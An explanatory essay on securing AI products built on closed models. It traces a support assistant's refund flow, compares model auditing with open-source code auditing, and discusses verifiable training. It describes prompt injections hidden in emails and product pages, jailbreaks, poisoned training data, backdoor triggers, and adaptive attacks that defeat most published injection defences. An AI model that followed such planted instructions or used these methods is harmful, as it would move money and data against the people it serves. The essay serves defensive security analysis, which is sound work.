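# The security limits of building products on closed AI models

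## What a product built on a closed model consists of, and who controls each part

Many AI products run on a language model that a different company trained. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and serves it to other companies and people. The vendor builds and sells a product that uses the model. The vendor's software uses an API (application programming interface) to send text to the provider's computers over the internet and get text back. The model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to text. A model is closed when the provider keeps the weights and everyone else can use the model only through an API or an app.

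A vendor that builds on a closed model is therefore responsible to its customers for a product whose central part, the model, it cannot inspect. What it can secure depends on which of the other parts it controls.

### One request, from email to refund

One example is a support assistant that a vendor sells to online shops. It reads customers' emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

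The email reaches the vendor's server, where the vendor's software assembles one long text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions to be polite, discuss only orders, and refund no more than $50 without asking a person. The software then adds retrieved documents, which are the few passages that best match the email from a searchable store the vendor keeps of the shop's returns policy and product pages. The text also describes the tools, which are functions in the vendor's code that the model can request. In this example, one tool looks up an order and another issues a refund. The customer's email goes in last. Markers label the source of each part, and providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight, but the model receives everything as a single stream and doesn't strictly separate instructions from other text.

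The software sends this text through the API, and the provider may run its own filters over it. The model then breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the weights. This computation produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every token that could come next. The provider's software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In this case the output is a short structured request to call the order look-up tool with the order number from the email, not yet a reply to the customer.

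The model cannot look anything up, so the vendor's code reads the request, queries the shop's database and calls the provider again with the order record added to the text. The second output contains a request for a $34 refund. The vendor's code can check that the order belongs to the sender, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the amount is under $50. Such checks are guardrails, which are restrictions placed around a model without changing its weights. Filters that scan the incoming email or the outgoing reply are also guardrails. If the checks pass, the code pays the refund and calls the model once more to write the reply to the customer.

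The vendor may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The vendor uploads the examples, such as two thousand old support exchanges, and the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting variant but never gives the vendor its weights. Providers can also stop selling fine-tuning, as OpenAI's customers discuss in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

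### Who holds what

The table shows the usual arrangement. Rolling back means returning to an earlier version.

| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can log it | Who can roll it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Vendor; the provider receives a copy with each call | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Tools, permissions and the vendor's guardrails | Vendor; the provider receives the tool descriptions | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
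| Retrieved documents | Vendor; the provider receives the passages sent | Vendor, and anyone whose text gets into the store | Vendor | Vendor, if it saved earlier copies |
| Customer's email | Vendor and provider | The customer | Vendor; the provider under its own retention terms | Nobody |
| Provider's filters | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Base model's weights | The provider holds the numbers; nobody can read behaviour off them | Provider | Provider, as a history of versions | Provider; the vendor can choose among versions still on offer |
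| Fine-tuned variant | As for the weights; the vendor can read its own examples | Vendor supplies examples, provider trains | Vendor and provider | Vendor, while the provider still serves an earlier version |
| Activations during a request | Provider, with special instruments | Provider | Almost nobody in practice | Nobody |
| Training data and training code | The provider holds them; nobody can read all the data in depth | Provider; outsiders, by publishing text that it collects | Provider | Nobody, short of training a new model |

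The entries about reading the weights and the training data need some justification, since the provider has both. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour, and that the training data of leading models is too large for people or automated tools to inspect closely enough to find vulnerabilities. The provider's engineers have far better tools than the vendor, but they still cannot open a file and find the line that decides about refunds.

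Logging matters most after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical incident involving a product similar to the support assistant. A financial advisory firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can use its own logs to show that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it cannot show what caused the behaviour. The cause is a poisoned set of fine-tuning examples, and only the provider has the internal evidence to trace it. When an outside regulator investigates, the provider has already updated the model.

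This case is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the evidence is split because different parties hold different parts of the product. The full text that the model received is usually lost once the request ends unless somebody logged it, and the retrieval store changes whenever someone edits a document, so the vendor has to save both as the product runs.

The vendor should not rely on the provider to keep a copy of its conversations. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an addition under which automated systems look for misuse across related requests, while the company's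 staff see only the category and severity of an alert. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible child abuse material for manual review. Zero Data Retention is good for the privacy of the shop's customers, but it also means that the vendor's own record of a conversation may be the only one.

The vendor has the least control over rolling back. It can restore last week's system prompt in a minute, but it can return to last year's model only if the provider still serves it. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 lists dated model versions that were to be removed from the API on July 23, and under OpenAI's shutdown schedule a fine-tuned version is shut down along with its base model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model behind an API can also change without notice, and that an interface can hide content filters sitting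 on top of the model. A vendor testing the model may therefore be measuring the filter without knowing it.

### Kinds of model and kinds of access

If the vendor had chosen an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek V4, it could have downloaded the weights and run the assistant on its own machines. It would then control the weights and activations and have to supply any filters itself, and nobody could withdraw the version it uses. It would still lack access to the training data, because developers of open-weight models usually publish neither the data nor the training code. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from Partnership on AI, describes how separate companies can train, adapt and host an open model and build applications on it. With a closed model, one company tends to do several of these jobs, which may make it simpler to say who is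 accountable but limits what outsiders can see.

A fully transparent model comes with its weights, training data and training code, though having all these files is not like having a program's source code. Zingg and colleagues' examples include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Swiss model Apertus. They count a model as fully transparent if the developer has published a large part of the training data, so they include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 even though NVIDIA lacked the rights to redistribute some of it.

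How much an auditor can learn about any of these models depends on the auditor's access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out terms that later papers on auditing have adopted. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. With that access, an auditor could send the support assistant several hundred emails containing disguised instructions and count the resulting refunds, though how much such testing can find is disputed.

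Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a wrongful refund call on some email. An auditor who sees only outputs must send that email about a thousand times to expect one failure, whereas one who sees the probabilities can estimate the risk from far fewer attempts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reason for wanting this access.

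White-box access means seeing and changing the model's weights and activations. An auditor who has it can calculate how small changes in an email would shift the model's output, and use that to search for wording that triggers a refund instead of guessing. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, internal test results and staff. It would let an auditor check whether the provider ever tested the model with tools that move money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as including grey-box access, and grey-box as including black-box, but treats outside-the-box access as separate, since someone can have all the weights and know nothing about the data. In practice, outsiders often get black-box access through the API, and the developer decides whether they get even that.

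Researchers draw the lines between these terms differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as outside-the-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun differ more sharply, describing a firm as grey-box if it has its own prompts, logs and tool records but no view inside the model. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, that firm has black-box access to the model and complete access to what it built itself. Casper and colleagues' usage is more helpful for a vendor, because even excellent logs of the product give no view inside the model.

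### Who might attack, and from where

Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries by their position relative to the model. The one closest to the vendor is a hostile user, or a hostile author of something the model reads. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its provider or vendor has forbidden. For example, a customer might jailbreak the support assistant into requesting a $400 refund with a story about a manager's approval. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. Zingg and colleagues describe a seller whose product page contains hidden text that makes shopping agents buy a more expensive item. A supplier could similarly target the support assistant by hiding instructions in a product page in the retrieval store.

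The distinction is less clear for an assistant that reads email. The customer is its user, but the email is also material that the assistant reads on the shop's behalf, so an instruction in the signature to approve all refunds fits either term. The distinction matters little to the vendor, since the text arrives by the same route and can trigger the same tools.

An outsider who poisons training data acts from much further away, publishing text where providers are likely to collect it, such as forums and code repositories, without knowing whether or when a provider will do so. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A support assistant with a backdoor might handle every email correctly except those containing one odd phrase, and approve whatever the senders of those emails request. The same attacker could alter a published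 model and pass it off as the original, which endangers people who download weights but not a vendor that uses an API. A vendor that fine-tunes on old emails creates a smaller poisoning risk of its own, because its customers wrote part of the training data.

An insider at the provider can access the data, the training code or the weights directly, but has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who slips in training examples that make the model more likely to write insecure code.

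The remaining adversary is a dishonest provider, which might serve a different model from the one it advertises, or release one that passes audits but acts against its users, for instance by covertly sending their data to the provider. With a closed model, the provider would not need to collect the data covertly, because every call already sends customers' emails to its servers. The vendor can rely only on the contract and the provider's word about what happens to them there.

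Of these four, the vendor can act directly only against the hostile user or author. The vendor's software handles their text before it reaches the model and any tool call before it runs, and the vendor can also block senders and clean up its document store. It has no comparable control over the provider's data collection, staff or training runs. Still, a guardrail in the vendor's code works regardless of the cause. The $50 check blocks a request for $400 whether a customer's story, a poisoned forum post or an employee of the provider caused it. But a guardrail can stop only harm that has to pass through the vendor's code. It can't catch a false answer that looks right or protect data the provider already has.

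### Inspecting, hardening and restricting

"Securing the model" can refer to different jobs. One is inspection, which means finding out how the model behaves, or why. A vendor that sends its assistant a thousand hostile emails and counts the bad refund requests has inspected the model through the API, but this doesn't make the model any harder to fool.

Hardening means changing a system so that a class of attack no longer works. Hardening the model itself requires changing its weights, which the provider controls. Even the provider has no easy and dependable way to do this. Zingg and colleagues report that light repairs such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes hide the flaw better instead of removing it. A filter that recognises a known injection phrase is not hardening, because an attacker can reword the injection to get past it.

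Restricting limits what the model's output can trigger without changing the model. The model usually follows the $50 limit when the system prompt asks it to, but if the vendor's code enforces the limit, no email can override it as long as the code is correct. Sometimes a restriction on the model also hardens the product. If the refund function can pay only the card used for the order, no wording will send the money to a stranger's account, because the code contains no function that would carry out such a transfer, even if the model outputs a request for one.

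## How auditing open-source code differs from auditing a model

People who want AI companies to publish their models often point to open-source software. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, and let anyone read, run and change it. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond reduced the security case for doing this to a slogan: given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. The slogan skips most of the argument, which needs five premises:

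1. Anyone can read the source code.
2. A competent reader can tell from it what the program does.
3. The program that people run really came from that code.
4. A programmer can fix a flaw by changing a few lines.
5. Users can install the fix, or maintain their own copy if the developers won't supply one.

Suppose the vendor of the support assistant uses an open-source library to unpack email attachments. If all five premises hold, the vendor can read how the library handles a malformed file, confirm that the copy on its server was built from that code, and fix a bug at any time without asking anyone. It can do none of this with the closed model. If the provider published the model, how much of this the vendor could do would depend on which premises also hold for the model.

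### How a reproducible build works

Developers usually distribute a program as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. A user learns little about the binary from reading the source if the binary was built from different code. A reproducible build lets users check that the binary came from the source they read.

The developers publish an exact version of the source and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. They record the compiler version, libraries and settings they used, and remove anything that would make two builds differ, such as the timestamps some tools write into the file. An outsider then builds the same source with the same setup and compares the result with the official binary bit by bit. A match shows that the published source and tools produce the official binary. A mismatch may come from tampering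 or from a leftover difference such as a timestamp, so someone has to investigate the cause.

An ordinary computer can usually run this check in minutes or hours, so several strangers can repeat it, and an attacker would have to fool all of them. Not every project supports the check, but Zingg and colleagues note that more are moving toward supporting it.

### Where the argument fails for software

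Two builds can match and still both contain a backdoor. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a backdoor he had built into a compiler. Whenever the compiler processed the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He could then compile once, install the resulting binary and delete the changes from the source. From then on, clean source produced a bugged compiler, which produced a bugged login program. Everyone who rebuilt the login program with that compiler would get the same bugged file, so their copies would match.

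David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation showed that users can check whether a compiler matches its source code, so Thompson was too pessimistic in concluding that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. Wheeler compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source and its builds are reproducible, the final file is identical to the suspect one. The user still has to trust that the two compilers don't share a backdoor, but that takes much less trust than relying on one company's word.

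Although anyone can audit open-source code, usually nobody does. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on, had a function that let a client send a short text and get it back to show that the connection was alive. The client also stated the text's length, and the code never checked that number. A client could send a few bytes, state a length of about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to those bytes in the server's memory, possibly including encryption keys. One of the project's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the flaw, later named Heartbleed. It entered the public repository on the last day of 2011 and stayed until April 2014. The fix was a simple length check, but each operator had to install it and replace any keys that an attacker might already have copied. When researchers notified the operators of vulnerable servers, patching rose by almost half.

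Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021, cast further doubt on the last premise. Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to write log entries. If an attacker got a server to log a certain string, for instance by typing it into a username field, the library could fetch code from the attacker's machine and run it. The feature responsible had been in the public source code for eight years. Commercial products often used Log4j indirectly, through other libraries, so many companies didn't know they were running it and had to find it before they could patch it. The first fix was incomplete, so they had to patch again.

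The published and distributed code of xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, differed. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of a backdoor, an extra line of code, existed only in the release archives and not in the project's repository. Most of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. When someone built a Debian or RPM package from the release archive, a hidden script unpacked those files and added their contents to the library, which then interfered with remote logins. A reproducible build from the archive would have matched the distributed package, but comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line.

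Freund found the backdoor after noticing that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the running program to find out why, rather than reading its source code. The attacker had hidden the backdoor in files of compressed data, which code reviewers tend to skip. A model's weights are also a large file of data that nobody can read, but they make up almost the whole product.

Comparisons of open and closed software have been inconclusive, as these cases would suggest. Zingg and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Guido Schryen that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. In 2002, the security engineer Ross Anderson argued on theoretical grounds that openness helps attackers and defenders about equally unless something favors one side. Publishing code allows people to review it but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

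### AI reviewers in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began doing much of the work of auditing open-source code. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real. A shortage of people to read the code, the problem behind Heartbleed, no longer looked like the main constraint on finding flaws.

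Fixing the flaws was much slower. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, partly because many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

How well the project has gone since is disputed. The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. It compares 37,966 findings with 217 marked as fixed on November 2. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) examines the same figures and finds that 217 counts only the flaws with "fixed" as their status in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws, and the fairer comparison is with the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to them, which gives about one in eight.

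Anthropic's accuracy rate of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. Of 34 published reports, VulnCheck counts 19 that they rejected as not being vulnerabilities and six that they confirmed, all of low severity.

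Checking reports before sending them helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Organisations with staff to repair their own code have also moved faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model.

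Attackers can also use AI to read open-source code. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until a fix is ready protects users less than it used to. A published fix can be such a clue. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Bressers interviewed a researcher who looks for fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a version that users run. Finding such gaps used to be very hard but is now easy.

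AI has made it far more likely that someone reads public code, so the main difficulty is now repairing the code and getting the repairs installed. Both are held back by shortages of labour and organisation, which money and better tools can ease.

### The same premises applied to a model

If the provider of the support assistant's model published all of its weights, training data and training code, anyone could read them. But they would be hard to understand, because no line in the weights or the data corresponds to a rule about refunds.

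Testing is incomplete even for ordinary programs. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, draw on an argument by the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner about the number of paths through a program. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion paths. Testers can try only a sample and must use the results to predict how the program will behave on the rest. Programmers can also read an ordinary program's code and prove that some rules hold on every path, but people auditing a model have to rely mostly on predictions from tests.

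Low interpretability also hinders attackers. Zingg and colleagues point out that someone who poisons training data can't know in advance exactly what the resulting model will do.

Models are also harder to repair than software. Most security patches to software change only a few lines, but further training doesn't reliably repair a model, so the only way to be certain that a particular flaw is gone is to retrain the model from scratch. Zingg and colleagues add that even this would not make the model safe in general. A model produces new text by design, so it can produce harmful text even after training on clean data. There is also no established way to deliver a repair to everyone who has downloaded the weights, and users who have fine-tuned their copies may find that the new version doesn't work with their changes.

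Zingg and colleagues also point out that software flaws and model flaws can harm different people. A company that runs vulnerable software is usually the victim, so it has a reason to patch, and each patch leaves attackers with one fewer target. If somebody jailbreaks a model to get help with a biological weapon, the victims are other people. The attacker has no reason to install a safer version and, once the weights are public, can keep using the old one forever. This difference matters less for the support assistant. If a customer tricks it into paying a false refund, the shop loses money, so the vendor has a strong reason to apply a fix if someone can supply one. A closed model has an advantage here, because the provider can replace it for all its customers at once.

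Zingg and colleagues compare the three cases by how far a user has to trust the developer. In condensed form:

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user takes on trust | That the API serves the advertised model, that training was sound, that nobody planted anything, and that updates won't change the behaviour | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle; in practice, that the code is complete and that its build tools, dependencies and signing systems are sound |
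| What the user can check | Outputs only, with test prompts, benchmarks and comparisons that might reveal a swapped model | Also file hashes, training code, searches of the data, probes of the weights and partial retraining | File hashes, reproducible builds, code review, automated analysis and sometimes formal proof |
| What a dishonest developer must get past | Users' complaints, safety tests and any audits the law requires | All of that, plus inspection of the published files | Reviewers and tools that can read the code |

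An open model gives users more to check than a closed one. Anyone who runs the published weights knows that the model hasn't changed without notice. Anyone with the training data can search it for benchmark questions to check whether a high score came from training on the answers. Reviewers can audit the training code as they would any other code. They can also catch malicious scripts, which have come with some models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Much of what researchers know about attacks on closed models comes from work on open-weight ones.

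Zingg and colleagues doubt that publication would also keep developers honest through fear of being caught. A software company that ships a binary different from its published code risks detection, since anyone can rebuild the program and compare the two. That threat is weak where nobody has a working check. Whether their doubt is justified depends on whether anyone can check a model against what its developer published, as a reproducible build allows for a program.

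### Checking where the weights came from

Auditors can't verify a model's weights by training it again from the published data and code, because the new weights won't match the old ones even when everyone is honest. Training consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers, and computers round as they go, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different chips add in different orders, and the small discrepancies build up over thousands of training steps. Retraining a leading model would also cost more than almost any outsider could pay.

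Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- In proof-of-learning, the developer saves records during training and a verifier repeats selected stretches, accepting small differences. Later work showed that the method isn't robust. Since a backdoor may need only a few training examples, an approximate match also leaves room for one.
- In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer produces mathematical evidence of having followed the procedure without revealing the data. Producing it costs far too much for practical use.
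- Attested training runs the important steps inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The hardware hashes the code it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip maker has certified, and the training code adds hashes of the data and the finished weights. A user can compare all of these with the published files. The user then trusts the chip maker, and the seal, instead of the developer. So far the method works only for small models and for fine-tuning. With a closed model, the public couldn't complete the check, because it needs the data, code and weights to compare.
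- Verifiable training makes the computation itself repeatable, so that an auditor can redo it and demand an exact match.

The most complete example of verifiable training is OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) wrote a software library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every supported chip. It calculates each random number from a starting value and a position in the sequence, so the choice of chip doesn't affect the number. They also arranged the training data as one fixed stream, regardless of the number of processors, and fixed the order in which the processors combine their results.

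An auditor can therefore take a saved state of the model and repeat a training step on a single home computer. The computer works through the portions of data that 48 processors handled in parallel, adds up the results in the prescribed order, updates the weights and compares hashes. The check passes only if every bit matches. When faults interrupted the original run, the team used such comparisons to confirm that each restart repeated the earlier steps exactly.

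This is the closest thing to a reproducible build that anyone has shown for a language model, but it takes far more work. The run took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days on 48 high-end processors, so repeating it on one such processor would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. For full assurance, the volunteers must cover every step, because undisclosed data could have entered at any step they skipped.

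OPEN-1B is also small and weak. It has 1.61 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 400 billion tokens of text, a tenth as much as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. The team used less text partly because training ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software on the same machines. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The audit covers only this basic training. A support assistant would need further training to follow instructions, and an auditor would have to check that too.

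Better engineering could reduce all of these costs, but it would not show what the model had learned. The training collection contains 332 million documents, and reading each for one minute would take a person more than 600 years without sleep. An AI system could read faster, but a poisoned document need not look suspicious. If the published collection contained one, every step of the audit would still succeed, because the weights did come from that data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not remove biases, but they say an auditor can be certain which ones may be present. This is true only in the sense that the auditor knows which documents to search. The audit is still useful because it can expose a developer who trained on undisclosed data.

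Thompson's problem also applies here. Auditors check Gensyn's training run with RepOps, Gensyn's own library, which it describes as proprietary. If someone had tampered with RepOps, the training and the audit could produce the same wrong result. An independent library that followed the same rules would help detect this, just as a second compiler does in Wheeler's method.

### Closedness and opacity

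A vendor building on a closed model differs from an open-source user in two ways. The model is closed, so the vendor can't inspect its files. It is also opaque, meaning that even people who have the files can't read its behaviour from them. Publishing the model would remove only the first difference. Research might make models less opaque, and Zingg and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on today's tools.

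Customers can inspect even closed software if they hold it as a file. A company that buys a commercial PDF reader gets the binary but no source code. A disassembler turns the machine instructions into text that a specialist can follow, and a debugger shows what the program does as it runs. Freund did this kind of analysis for part of his work on xz. He traced compiled code from which the attacker had stripped the names, and found where it took over a function that checks login keys. Such work is slow, some licences forbid it, and developers can deliberately make it harder, but the company has the instructions and can read them. It can also keep an old version, cut it off from the network and watch what it tries to send.

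The vendor of the support assistant can do none of this because it never receives a file. The same is true of any hosted service, including a payroll program. But a specialist who was given the payroll program could find the rule that calculates overtime, while a disassembler would not help someone who was given a model's weights, which are numbers. The software that runs a model is short and fairly readable, and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. Two models with the same design can share all of that software and still behave quite differently because their weights differ.

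Several of the vendor's problems exist because the model is closed. The vendor can't confirm which version answers its calls, or stop that version from changing or disappearing. It can't tell whether the model or the provider's filter refused a request. It can't record the model's activations when a refund goes wrong, or use the weights to search for emails that would fool the assistant. It can't check whether the training data contains the benchmark questions behind an advertised score. It also has to send its customers' emails to the provider. If the model's files were published, the vendor could deal with all of these problems itself, given enough computing power.

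Auditors can check that a model's weights came from the stated data only if the developer made the training repeatable, or ran it on attesting hardware, from the start. If the developer trained the model in the usual way, publishing its files later wouldn't make this check possible.

Other problems come from the model's opacity. Neither the vendor nor the provider, which has the weights, can find out by inspection whether an odd phrase in an email would set off a backdoor, why the model approved one refund and refused another, or whether further training has removed a weakness or only hidden it. This limits what the vendor can usefully ask for in a contract. The provider can choose to disclose version histories, test results and a description of the training data, but it can't prove that the model contains no backdoor and can only promise it.

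## What guardrails around a closed model can and cannot guarantee

The vendor of the support assistant cannot inspect or repair the model, so most of the vendor's security work goes into the guardrails around the model. These guardrails are of two kinds, which give very different assurances.

A statistical guardrail lowers the rate of bad outcomes. The system prompt's instruction to refund no more than $50 is an example, because the model usually follows it. Another is a classifier, a small model trained to label an incoming email or an outgoing reply as safe or unsafe. A vendor can also use a second language model to judge whether a proposed refund looks legitimate. Any of these can be wrong about a particular email, and nobody can list those emails in advance.

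A structural guardrail limits what can happen whatever the model outputs. The vendor can leave out any tool for changing a customer's address, cap refunds at $50 each and $2,000 a day, hold larger refunds until a person approves them, or keep customers' text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. With the daily cap, even an attacker who controlled the model's entire output could not take more than $2,000 a day in refunds. A classifier's accuracy figure cannot guarantee such a maximum, and neither can the $50 limit alone, since an attacker could still take $15,000 with 300 fraudulent emails.

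A structural guardrail works only if its code is correct and every route to the money goes through it. Code can guarantee that a refund waits for a person's approval, but that person may click the button without reading the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

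### The arithmetic of filters

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 300 attempts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%. After 69 attempts, the attacker already has about a 50% chance of getting one through. If the classifier missed only 0.1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to reach the same 95%, and a program can send that many emails in an afternoon.

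Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Some targets are harder than others, so a run of failures suggests that the next attempt will fail too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

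Adding another filter helps less than it seems to. If the vendor uses both a classifier and a judge, the chance that a hostile email gets past both is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the judge's miss rate on the emails that the classifier missed. If each misses 1% and their failures are independent, one hostile email in 10,000 gets through, and an attacker who sends 300 has only a 3% chance of getting at least one past both. But if the judge misses half of the emails that fool the classifier, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples, one in 200 gets through and the attacker's chance rises to 78%.

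There is evidence that different models fail to some of the same attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and some strategies worked on several companies' models. The competition tested models rather than filters, but a judge is also a language model, so a vendor shouldn't assume that a judge from a different company will fail independently of the model it guards.

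Filters also block legitimate requests. At a million requests a day, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks about 1,000 of them. If 100 of the million requests are attacks and the filter catches 99, only about 9% of its alerts are real. A team that spends two minutes on each alert needs about 37 hours of work a day, most of it on false alarms. The vendor can loosen the filter to reduce this work, but it will then miss more attacks.

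### Attackers who adapt to the defence

To arrive at a figure like a 1% miss rate, developers have often tested their filters on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attackers' previously reported success rates against most of these defences were near zero.

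Their automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed a text, scored the defended system's response, and revised the most promising attempts. Depending on the defence, the researchers used a language model to suggest revisions, trained an attacking model by trial and error, or calculated changes from the target's weights. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated tools such as email and calendars while an attacker uses text to try to make it do something else.

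| Kind of defence | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

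The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences, but they are much higher than in the fixed tests. The benchmark's fixed attacks, for instance, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants broke every challenge.

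These tests were demanding because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, when they attacked a detector, could see its confidence score, which a stranger emailing the support assistant could not. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker, more realistic attacker, who sees only whether an attack worked and can revise it six times. On GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 0% to only 4.6%. PIGuard and the Protect AI detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the models needed.

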